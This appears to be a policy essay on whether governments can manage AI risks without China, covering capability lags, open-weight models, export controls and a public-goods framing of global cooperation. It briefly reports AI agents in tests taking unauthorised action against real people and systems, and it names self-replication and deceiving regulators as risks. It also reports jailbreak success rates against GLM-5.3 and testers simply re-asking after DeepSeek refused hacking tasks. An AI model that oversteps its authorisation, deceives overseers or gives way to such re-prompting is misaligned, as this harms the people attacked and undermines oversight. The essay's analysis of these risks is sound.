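# Cooperation with China on global AI risks in national foreign policy

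## AI risks that cross borders and China's place in AI

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats the other as a rival. Both have also publicly acknowledged that they share dangers from the technology. In 2023 they signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement from an international summit on AI safety. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that the declaration acknowledged AI could do catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. Governments that compete with China want to stay ahead of it or keep sensitive technology from it, but they may still need its cooperation against a common threat.

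The main questions are whether countries can handle the risks of AI without China, whether a state can compete and cooperate with another over the same technology at the same time, and how foreign policies, including China's, try to do both. The answers depend largely on which risk is at issue and how capable Chinese AI is.

### Some terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because these models change quickly, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines the term by what systems can do and sets no threshold of size or computing power. The report comes largely from Chinese institutions, with contributors from Alibaba, Huawei and several Western universities, so Chinese and Western researchers have this definition in common.

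A model's abilities are stored in its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most American frontier developers keep the weights private and sell access through an interface, where they can refuse requests and cut off users who abuse the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. That makes the model cheap to adapt, but users can also remove its guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. The developer also can't recall the model once copies are in circulation.

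Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. The practice is common and not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use when the aim is to build a competitor.

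Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The United States began them in 2020 under President Trump, and the Biden administration expanded them four times.

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1. American and Chinese officials held one such meeting on AI in Geneva in 2024. Track 2 dialogues are unofficial and bring together experts who have no authority to commit their governments. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from the two countries.

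### Four kinds of risk

Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance in cyberattacks or weapons development. It crosses borders most easily when the perpetrators are criminals, terrorists or other non-state actors. One measured example comes from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government testing bodies, examined Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They had it attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

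Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulation favored the attacker because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a built-in route to the goal, and the model started with a foothold in the network. The result therefore suggests only that someone who can run Kimi K3 and has already got into a small, badly defended company's network has some chance of taking it over. That is still worrying, because Moonshot planned to put the model online for anyone to download. The attacker, the victim and the developer could be in three different countries. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that neither the US nor the Chinese government can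 contain some cases of this kind alone.

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. If a system copied itself onto servers in several countries to avoid a shutdown, the government where it began could order the machines on its own territory switched off, but would have to ask other governments for help with the rest. Scientists from both countries addressed this kind of risk at one of the unofficial dialogues, where they listed autonomous replication and the deception of regulators among the "red lines" that AI should not cross.

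Nobody can yet say how likely this is. Qiao and colleagues put loss of control, deception and self-replication in their gravest category, "Catastrophic and Existential Risks", but say the conditions that might trigger such events are poorly understood. They consider crime, false information and damage to critical systems more pressing today because these have already done harm. There is some sign that researchers in the two countries are finding similar risks. The Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's.

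AI could also cause a military accident or lead one side to misread the other. For example, a warning system could mistake an exercise for an attack and recommend a response within minutes. Officers on the other side would see forces moving and have no way of knowing that a software error was the cause. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, and Presidents Biden and Xi reached an understanding that AI should not control the decision to use them. There is less evidence on military risk than on misuse, partly because the relevant systems are secret. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that military risk is important but exclude it from their study.

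Competition can also lead to unsafe haste. A developer that expects a rival to release first has a reason to shorten its testing, and a government that fears falling behind has a reason to allow it. US Vice President JD Vance expressed this attitude when he said that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Release schedules can leave little time for outside checks. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. AISI and CAISI published their assessment on July 23, four days before that deadline, and called it preliminary because the way the model was hosted had allowed them to run only some of their tests. Outsiders cannot tell whether competition set that timetable, but haste from any cause makes each of the other dangers more likely, including for people in countries that are not competing.

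### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Evaluators usually express the gap between Chinese and American models in months. They take a Chinese model's score on a set of tests, find the earlier American model that scored about the same, and count the time between the two releases. The result depends heavily on the choice of tests.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into a single index. CAISI (2026) ran a suite of benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking skills. It compares open-weight models with closed ones rather than China with the United States, but the open models were Chinese.

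| Evaluator | Comparison | Period | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models, many benchmarks | Since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, same index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, suite of benchmarks | April 2026 | About 8 months |
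| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber tests | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 through most of 2025) |

These figures are more consistent than they seem. *Import AI 465*, an issue of Clark's newsletter (2026), gives the detail behind the British estimate. On 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, performed most like an Anthropic model released 4.3 months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored between two American models released in August and November 2025. That puts it roughly five to eight months behind, which is compatible with the American estimate of eight. The lag was somewhat larger on longer tasks, where a model has to carry an attack through a whole network.

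Some observers think the gap has almost closed. When Kimi K3 appeared, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking while costing 40% less. But Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship in June. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as summarised in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. This does not contradict the estimates in the table, because a small difference in scores can take months to make up.

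Kimi K3 was clearly behind the most capable American models on harder work. In the network attack described above, it got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for those models. AISI and CAISI also asked it to build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing on the target machine. The most capable models reached that outcome for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

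Comparisons between Chinese and American models go out of date quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in the autumn, scored 55 on a broad index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page ranked it fourth. 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026), a late October report for the South Korean newspaper ETNews, put it 3 points behind the best American model. By December 4, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap to the current best model shrinks with each Chinese release and jumps with each American one, so a single measurement is little evidence of the trend.

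박 also reports a result that counts against the view that China is weak in cyber skills. A small DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, came second overall on Artificial Analysis' cyber index in October, with a success rate of 57%. Chinese models may have improved a good deal since July. American models may also have lost points on the index by refusing tasks, since a refused task scores nothing. AISI and CAISI tested American models with their safeguards switched off, which an outside firm like Artificial Analysis may be unable to do.

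The estimates for 2026 point to a lag of about four to eight months, smaller on everyday questions and larger on long, difficult tasks. They mostly compare publicly available models, so the true lag could differ in either direction depending on what developers in either country have built but not released.

### Open weights and scarce chips

China leads in open-weight models. In April 2026 the world's three strongest were all Chinese, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and a model from the phone maker Xiaomi tied for first place, with DeepSeek V4 Pro just behind. In June Z.AI's GLM-5.2 had the strongest cyber skills of any open model, and Kimi K3 then beat it in the British and American tests.

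For misuse, this matters more than how the best closed models rank. A criminal who wants to run a powerful model on private machines, with no company watching, will probably choose a Chinese one, so what that criminal can do depends in part on what a few Chinese firms decide to publish. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI's warning that the growing cyber skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". On the figures above, a hacking skill that first appears in a closed American model appears in a downloadable one about half a year later, which gives defenders roughly that long to prepare.

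China's main weakness in AI is its supply of advanced chips. Chinese developers cannot freely import the best processors from American companies such as Nvidia, so some have rented computing power in data centres abroad. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for access to large amounts of this computing power.

Tighter limits on computing and distillation are affecting release schedules. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One of those people blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation,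 and said the new rule could push the launch into 2027. Z.AI has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which has about a quarter as many parameters as the delayed model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

Whether the lag grows in 2027 depends partly on how Chinese developers caught up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason, but two people familiar with the Chinese companies' work called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If the official is right, blocking distillation should set the companies back noticeably. If the other two are right, the companies already have much of what closed the gap, and the chip shortage will affect how far behind they fall more than blocking distillation will.

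## The claim that no global problem can be solved without China

Governments argued for working with China on climate change and disease long before they argued for it on AI. At Mansion House in London in April 2023, James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, said that no significant global problem "can be solved without China". He named climate change, pandemic prevention, economic instability and nuclear proliferation, but not AI. If he was right about those four, he may also be right about AI, but that depends on why each of those problems can't be solved without China.

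In *Our position on China*, the text of his speech, Cleverly (2023) supported the claim mainly with facts about China's size. China is the largest source of carbon emissions and of active ingredients for medicines, and it holds the world's largest store of health data. It had released more carbon in ten years than Britain had since the start of the industrial revolution. He concluded that giving up on dialogue with China would mean giving up on humanity's greatest problems. Some senior members of his party wanted a harder line. Contact was limited at the time. According to the BBC's *Foreign Secretary James Cleverly calls for constructive but robust relationship with China*, no British minister had visited China since Alok Sharma went to Tianjin for climate talks in 2021.

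### The steps of the argument

China's size does not by itself give anyone a reason to talk to it. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. China causes or controls a large share of the problem.
2. The problem stays unsolved unless every large contributor acts.
3. China will act enough only if other countries engage it.
4. So other countries must engage it.

Hardly anyone disputes China's importance. A UK Parliament (2024) briefing on British policy refers to "China's size and significance on nearly every global issue". The other two premises are more doubtful.

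China can do its part to reduce a risk without accepting a joint commitment. For example, it can build solar farms because it wants cheap power and an export industry, and the atmosphere still benefits. It can also sign a commitment and not keep it. Cleverly's sentence is only about participation (China doing its part), not agreement (China accepting a joint commitment). "Engagement" is also vague, since it might mean negotiating a treaty, sharing research, or keeping an embassy well staffed.

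### Five kinds of shared problem

Whether every large contributor has to act depends on how their efforts combine. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Economists used to assume that contributions to such a good simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities, in which what everyone gets depends on the smallest contribution (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot). His weakest-link example was an imaginary low-lying island where each resident builds a stretch of dyke. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the whole island floods if one resident builds too low.

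The economist Scott Barrett applied these ideas to countries in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) and in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007), where he distinguishes five types.

A single best effort needs only one capable country or group of countries. If one of them deflects an asteroid, everybody is safe. Aggregate effort depends on the total, as with greenhouse gases, where cutting a tonne in Chile helps as much as cutting a tonne in China. Weakest-link problems need every country, because a disease that survives in one can return to all the others. Mutual restraint requires countries to refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Coordination is needed when countries benefit from doing the same thing, as when international pilots and air traffic controllers use a common language and nobody gains by speaking a different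 one.

A made-up world of six states shows how much one absentee matters in each case. Two large states have 30 units of capacity each and four small ones have 10 each, for a total of 100. One of the large states refuses to take part.

| Type | What counts | All six take part | One large state stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The largest single effort | 30 | 30 |
| Aggregate effort | The sum of all efforts | 100 | 70 |
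| Weakest link | The lowest share of its own task that any state completes | 100% | 0% |
| Mutual restraint | Forbidden tests, if an unrestrained state runs one per unit of capacity | 0 | 30, or 60 if the other large state responds in kind |
| Coordination | Capacity using the common standard | 100 | 70 |

A problem that needs only a single best effort can still be solved when one large state is absent, because the other large state can do the job. If the solution depends on aggregate effort, the loss equals the absent state's share. If it depends on the weakest link, the absent state's size doesn't matter, and a state with 10 units would ruin an eradication campaign as surely as one with 30. Under mutual restraint, much of the damage comes from states that follow the first one to break it. Coordination is largely self-enforcing, since a state that stays out can reach only its own 30 units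 and would gain access to another 70 by joining.

The zero for weakest links is less bad than it looks, because nobody gains by leaving the work to others. Suppose two countries must each give up 1 unit to contribute, and each receives 2 units only if both contribute. If both do, each gains 1. If only one does, it loses 1 and the other gains nothing. So each wants to contribute as long as it trusts the other to. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this on people and found the least free riding when the weakest link determined the result and the most when the best shot did.

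Trust is not always enough, though, because some countries can't afford their part. According to Barrett's chapter, eradicating smallpox cost about $100 million more than controlling it and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Yet some poor countries could not eliminate the disease without help, rich countries gave little beyond what the World Health Organization (WHO) required, and the campaign nearly failed.

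Countries can also sometimes work around a weak link. Brooks argues in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that an islander who distrusts his neighbour can build a dyke around his own land. On a square island split between two owners, this takes 50% more wall than guarding his share of the coast. Countries do something similar when they stockpile vaccines. In such cases, a problem said to be unsolvable without China may just be more expensive to solve without it, and governments can ask whether they can bear the extra cost.

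### Climate change

Cleverly's claim fits climate change best. China produces 32% of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026) reports European Union data that put China's share of all greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 29.5%, compared with 11.1% for the United States and 8.3% for India. *Book Review* (2009), Anomaly's review of Barrett's book, points out that Monaco and Montenegro, by contrast, emit too little to affect the outcome.

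China's 32% comes to about 12.2 billion tonnes a year. The world can emit roughly another 150 billion tonnes before warming reaches 1.5°C. If every other country stopped emitting tomorrow and China continued at its current rate, China would use up that amount in about 12 years.

The budget for 2°C is much larger. Reccessary's *Global Carbon Budget 2025 shows rising emissions amid progress from 35 countries* gives a 2025 estimate of 1,055 billion tonnes. If the rest of the world cut its emissions in a straight line to zero by 2060 while China's stayed level, that budget would run out around 2069. Even at the looser target, cuts by every other country would only delay the point at which the budget is exceeded. But China could not solve the problem alone either. If it stopped emitting tomorrow and other countries carried on as they are, the 1.5°C budget would last about five years. Cleverly's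 claim that no global problem can be solved without China could also be made about the United States.

Engagement with China has produced some results on climate. In 2014 the Obama administration and China agreed on specific targets, and *Productive Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits their partnership with creating the political conditions for the Paris Agreement a year later. Zakaria (2021) noted in *Can we compete with China and also save the planet?* that the two countries' 2021 declaration had no such targets. China suspended climate talks with the US in 2022.

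China's participation does not guarantee a deal. The UN climate summit in Antalya, COP31, ended on November 22, 2026 without the overall pact its hosts had drafted. In *国际观察丨COP31落下帷幕 气候多边主义承压前行*, an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Zhang (2026) reports that the US federal government stayed away for the second year running. China took part and said it was deeply disappointed. The objections to the draft came from other parties. The European Union and Pacific island states rejected it because it did not mention fossil fuels directly, according to the Global Times' *Chinese environmental official expresses 'deep disappointment' as COP31 ends without major deal* (2026), and many poorer countries wanted clearer promises of money.

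China has done much to limit emissions without any new bargain. The Global Carbon Project estimates that China accounts for half of the emissions avoided worldwide through renewable energy and electric vehicles. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's CO2 emissions have now been 'flat or falling' for 21 months*, finds no growth in the country's emissions since March 2024. The Global Carbon Project instead finds slow growth in 2024 and 2025, and projects a fall of 0.9% in 2026. Much of that fall is due to the Iran conflict, which pushed up oil prices. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) puts the drop in China's oil emissions at 4.6%, while its coal emissions rose slightly.

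Commercial interest probably explains much of this, since China both buys and makes more clean energy technology than the United States. This is evidence against the idea that China acts only when others negotiate with it, but it may still not act enough. In the calculations above, level emissions of 12 billion tonnes a year exhaust the budget. The best argument for continuing to negotiate is that a country that cuts emissions only as far as its own interest takes it will usually cut less than the rest of the world needs.

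### Pandemics

Pandemic prevention is several problems, and one of them, learning how to make a vaccine, takes only one successful effort. An American charity paid for the research behind both polio vaccines, which are used all over the world, and China's help was not needed.

Early warning is different because it depends on the country where the outbreak starts. When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in China, the authorities kept it secret, and within weeks it had spread around the world. Barrett's chapter notes that this secrecy broke no rule. The International Health Regulations, the main global rules on infectious disease, then required governments to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. China's secrecy mattered because the disease started there, rather than because of the size of its economy or population. A small country that hid an outbreak could have done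 as much harm, although a large population does give new diseases more chances to emerge.

After SARS, the members of the WHO negotiated stronger regulations, including a stricter duty to report, and these applied to China when COVID-19 broke out. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the new virus, and vaccine developers abroad started work from it within days. But in March 2021 the WHO's director-general said that the international team studying the origins of the virus had found it hard to get raw data in China. The stronger regulations had not secured dependable access to data, because no one can compel a government to open its hospital records.

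Other countries can partly protect themselves with stockpiles and better public health at home. Writing about bioterrorism, Barrett expects governments to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, because each gets only a fraction of the benefit from prevention and cannot count on the others to contribute. Governments probably face similar incentives with natural outbreaks. Limiting the damage at home is the equivalent of Brooks' private dyke, and after COVID-19 few people would call it an adequate substitute for early warning.

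### Nuclear proliferation

Barrett treats non-proliferation as mutual restraint, in a table that AI Impacts (2016) reproduces, and securing nuclear materials as a weakest-link problem. China's share of the problem is hard to quantify. The states that cause most alarm are much smaller, and China matters mainly for its influence over them. It is North Korea's largest trading partner, and as a permanent member of the UN Security Council it can veto sanctions.

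Engagement has had limited success. China hosted six-country talks on North Korea's weapons from 2003, but North Korea still tested its first nuclear device in 2006. China then voted for UN sanctions for about a decade, but in May 2022 it joined Russia in vetoing new ones. China also helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left in 2018.

States sometimes restrain themselves without a treaty. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even when it would have helped militarily, and Barrett attributes this to a taboo. The taboo lasts because each nuclear power fears the consequences of breaking it. China's participation is essential to the taboo but does not depend on a signed promise.

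Economic instability, the remaining problem on Cleverly's list, is too broad to fit any one type. The nearest he came to an example was a war over Taiwan, which he said would destroy $2.6 trillion of world trade. Avoiding that war also depends on mutual restraint among very few states, including China.

### Colistin in animal feed

Cleverly gave a smaller example of successful engagement, involving the antibiotic colistin. Doctors reserve colistin for infections that little else can treat, but farmers in China were adding it to animal feed. He said China's agriculture ministry restricted this use in 2017 because of British research, and that sales fell by 90%.

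The research was joint work by British and Chinese scientists, who reported in 2015 that a gene found in Chinese pigs and patients lets bacteria pass colistin resistance to one another. The ministry had its own patients to protect, and Britain seems to have offered no concession in return. China took part without an agreement, but modest engagement helped bring this about by giving Chinese officials evidence they could use.

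It is harder to say whether this made "everyone in the world safer", as Cleverly put it. Barrett classes antibiotic resistance as a weakest-link problem because resistant bacteria that develop on farms in one country can travel to all the others. A ban in China seems likely to help even while farmers elsewhere keep using the drug, although a strict weakest-link reading implies that it would achieve nothing. Bacteria adapt faster where more of them are exposed to the drug, so a large cut in a country with that many pigs should slow the process, and resistance then behaves partly like an aggregate problem. Still, a fall in sales does not show how much resistance fell, or whether the ministry would have acted without British help.

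### The critics and their answer

Luke de Pulford, who runs an international alliance of legislators critical of Beijing, called this claim Cleverly's "worst howler" in PoliticsHome's *Forging closer ties with China is naïve*. He wrote that Xi Jinping had never kept a climate promise and used the issue as a bargaining chip, and that local governments in China had approved more coal power in the first quarter of 2023 than in all of 2021. He also wrote that many people had died because China covered up the start of the pandemic, and that Beijing had kept Taiwan out of international discussions of how to control it. A few months later, some members of Parliament objected on similar grounds to inviting China to Britain's AI summit. One of them, Graham Stringer, told PoliticsHome, "We do not want to be cooperating with China."

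Most of de Pulford's evidence supports the view that China matters, since a government that hides outbreaks and approves coal plants can prevent a solution. But the evidence undermines the hope that talking will change China's behaviour. If ministers believe that nothing can be solved without China, they can count any meeting as progress and never find a reason to stop. Cleverly said that engagement was not "an end in itself" and listed results, but only the one on colistin concerned a danger to public health or the climate. The others were an amended draft of a procurement law, £600 million of licences for British fund managers, and a China-based development bank's decision to freeze its projects in Russia.

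Gabriel Collins and Andrew Erickson made a more radical objection in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. They accepted that China has to cut its emissions but denied that negotiation would make it do so. In a passage quoted in Rice University's *Competition, not cooperation, will incentivize emissions reductions in China*, they wrote that Beijing would "impose unacceptable costs while failing to deliver". They wanted a coalition of countries to put economic pressure on China first, and expected useful talks only afterwards. Their longer report, *China's Climate Cooperation Smokescreen*, warned the Biden administration against conceding vital interests up front just to get talks started.

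In *Can America Trust China to Fight Climate Change?* (Geall, Peters and colleagues), three researchers at British institutions replied that the United States would not reach its climate goals "by picking a fight with China". Collins and Erickson answered by citing China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, who had said that the United States could not keep challenging China over Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong and still expect its help. They took his remark as proof that Beijing puts leverage ahead of the climate.

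Defenders of engagement can concede that and still think talks worthwhile, since a government can hold talks without making concessions to get them. Chatham House's *Cleverly’s calculation makes ambivalence a clear policy* (2023) called Cleverly's position the best judgement available in the circumstances, because it combined dialogue with warnings about China's military build-up and its repression. It also warned that trying to do both can fail.

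Efforts to protect the ozone layer suggest that pressure and negotiation work better together than either side of that exchange acknowledged. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out ozone-destroying chemicals, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. From 1990 it also paid developing countries the extra cost of complying. China joined in 1991. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no comparable penalty and set targets only for rich countries, so China had no target to meet and the United States never ratified it. Anomaly adds that the chemicals Montreal banned had cheap substitutes, whereas low-carbon energy was expensive at the time. Complying with Montreal therefore required much less of China than cutting greenhouse gas emissions would have.

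## Whether AI risks can be managed without China's agreement

Even without a treaty, a Chinese company can hold back a dangerous AI model because its managers or regulators want it to. If it doesn't, other countries can still protect themselves to some degree. How well they can do so depends heavily on whether the risk is misuse, loss of control, military accidents or unsafe haste.

### The four risks

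Keeping a dangerous AI ability away from criminals requires every developer that can build it to restrict access. If five companies restrict a model that can break into banks and a sixth puts an equivalent online, criminals will use the sixth. Few developers can build such models, and most countries have none, but several are Chinese, and Chinese companies publish the strongest downloadable models. Those companies would therefore have to test each model before release and hold back or weaken the dangerous ones.

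At least one Chinese lab has begun to manage AI risks without any agreement. In August 2026, Z.AI announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at exploiting security flaws that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay.

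*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards on Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but AISI had a similar experience with DeepSeek V4 Pro. When that model refused a hacking task, the testers usually just asked again.

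Other countries can fix their own software, but they have fewer options against biological misuse. A pathogen released anywhere can reach them, and people can't be protected as quickly as software can be patched. Singer cites the physical security of biological laboratories as an example of a protection needed worldwide. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. AISI found in October 2026 that this works well on open-weight models of proteins, but that further training by a user may undo it.

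Preventing loss of control involves two types of problem. Finding a reliable way to keep AI systems under control may take only a single best effort, since a laboratory in Hangzhou can use a method discovered in London. Applying the method is a weakest-link problem, because one escaped system could spread from wherever it started. China would have to test and contain its own most capable systems, because no other country can do that for it.

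For now, most of this risk probably lies outside China, because the most capable systems do. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, AI models undergoing security tests got through to real computer systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The models came from four American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. In one of AISI's own tests, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Western evaluators mostly test American models, so similar incidents in China may have gone unreported. Even so, the United States and Britain can act on these failures without China's agreement.

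Avoiding a military accident depends on mutual restraint among a few armed states. Each can keep people in charge of its own nuclear weapons and benefits from doing so whatever the others do. Biden and Xi affirmed the principle of human control over nuclear weapons in 2024. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), neither made his policy depend on the other's. The two sides negotiated only when and how to announce the principle.

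However cautious the United States is, a faulty Chinese warning system could still endanger Americans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry that nuclear states that are losing ground may be tempted to automate launch decisions. They cite the precedent of the Soviet "dead hand", which was built to order a retaliatory strike if the leadership was dead. To reduce the danger, China's armed forces would have to keep people in charge of launch decisions and explain ambiguous events quickly, which other governments can request but cannot do themselves.

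Slowing down unsafe development also requires mutual restraint, but a developer that is four to eight months ahead can spend part of that time on testing and still be ahead. An American company's closest competitor is usually another American company, so a testing rule that bound all American companies would remove much of the competitive pressure without China's involvement. China's conduct becomes decisive once the extra testing has used up the lead.

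### How a hacking ability spread in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. That month AISI tested the model on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

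Defenders had a head start because attackers had no copy of Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, which by July included 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Participants used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

Kimi K3 succeeded once at the same attack in July, less than four months after Mythos Preview was announced in April. UK AISI and CAISI noted that the best closed models could by then complete it in 6 or 7 attempts out of 10. The ability to turn a software flaw into a complete working attack took slightly longer to spread. GLM-5.3, whose weights were public about five months after the announcement, was close to Mythos Preview in this ability.

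Some defences stop working for good once the weights are public, while others work as well as before.

| Defence | While only closed models have the ability | After a downloadable model has it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Stop many attackers | Users can remove them |
| Monitoring users and banning abusers | Works on the developer's own service | Fails on private machines |
| Withdrawing the model | Works | Impossible |
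| Giving defenders access first | Gives them a head start | Helps only with newer, stronger models |
| Finding and fixing flaws | Protects everyone who installs the fix | Still protects them |
| Good passwords, divided networks, intrusion alarms | Help | Still help |

The length of the head start matters because fixes take time to reach people. In mid-2026, AISI estimated that downloadable models lag closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw, the vendor issues a fix a month later, and half the machines still without the fix install it in each month after that. If a downloadable model can find the same flaw after four months, 12.5% of machines are still exposed. If it takes seven months, 1.6% are.

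Real networks also contain machines that nobody updates. If those make up a tenth of the total, the exposed shares rise to about 21% and 11%, and no head start can bring the figure below 10%. Attackers can also learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and GLM-5.3 and its closed predecessors are good at building attacks from known flaws.

Closed models have since become more capable. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a better-protected simulated network, in every completed run. Its designers had not deliberately left a way in. The models had their safeguards switched off, faced no active defenders and had some extra access because of a setup error. Even so, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

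AISI was already testing GPT-6 Astra in September. If downloadable models still lag by four to seven months, one with similar skills will appear between late January and late April 2027. It could appear later, because a shortage of chips is delaying Chinese releases. AISI warned in July that its estimate of the lag could not be used to predict whether downloadable models would repeat the biggest recent jumps in capability.

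### Keeping a lead through export controls

Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train frontier models and run many copies of them. A country that can buy fewer chips should therefore reach each level of ability later and make less use of it. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite, wants tighter chip controls to make the American lead as large as possible.

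The best evidence that the controls have an effect comes from Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and had never been money. Moonshot reportedly fears that its releases will slow if it loses its overseas computing. Both companies want more chips, which gives them some reason to exaggerate, but Z.AI's missed November launch suggests that the shortage is real.

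A longer interval between releases widens the average gap by less than the added time. If each new Chinese model is four months behind the American frontier at release and the frontier advances steadily, then with a release every six months the lag grows from four months to ten before the next model arrives, and averages seven. With a release every twelve months, it grows to sixteen and averages ten. Controls that caused this slowdown would add three months to the average lag, or more if the chip shortage also made each new model weaker.

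Critics can point out that four years after Washington imposed its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, China lagged by only about four to eight months. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the American rules. Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad and distilled American models. Supporters answer that these are loopholes Washington is now trying to close, and that the lag might have disappeared without the controls. Nobody can observe whether it would have, but 2027 should be a better test than anything so far, with the November rule on overseas computing in force.

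The controls can only delay misuse, because a criminal doesn't need a data centre. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The case for the controls is stronger where scale matters, for example in running thousands of AI agents for research or for an army.

### American companies that use Chinese models

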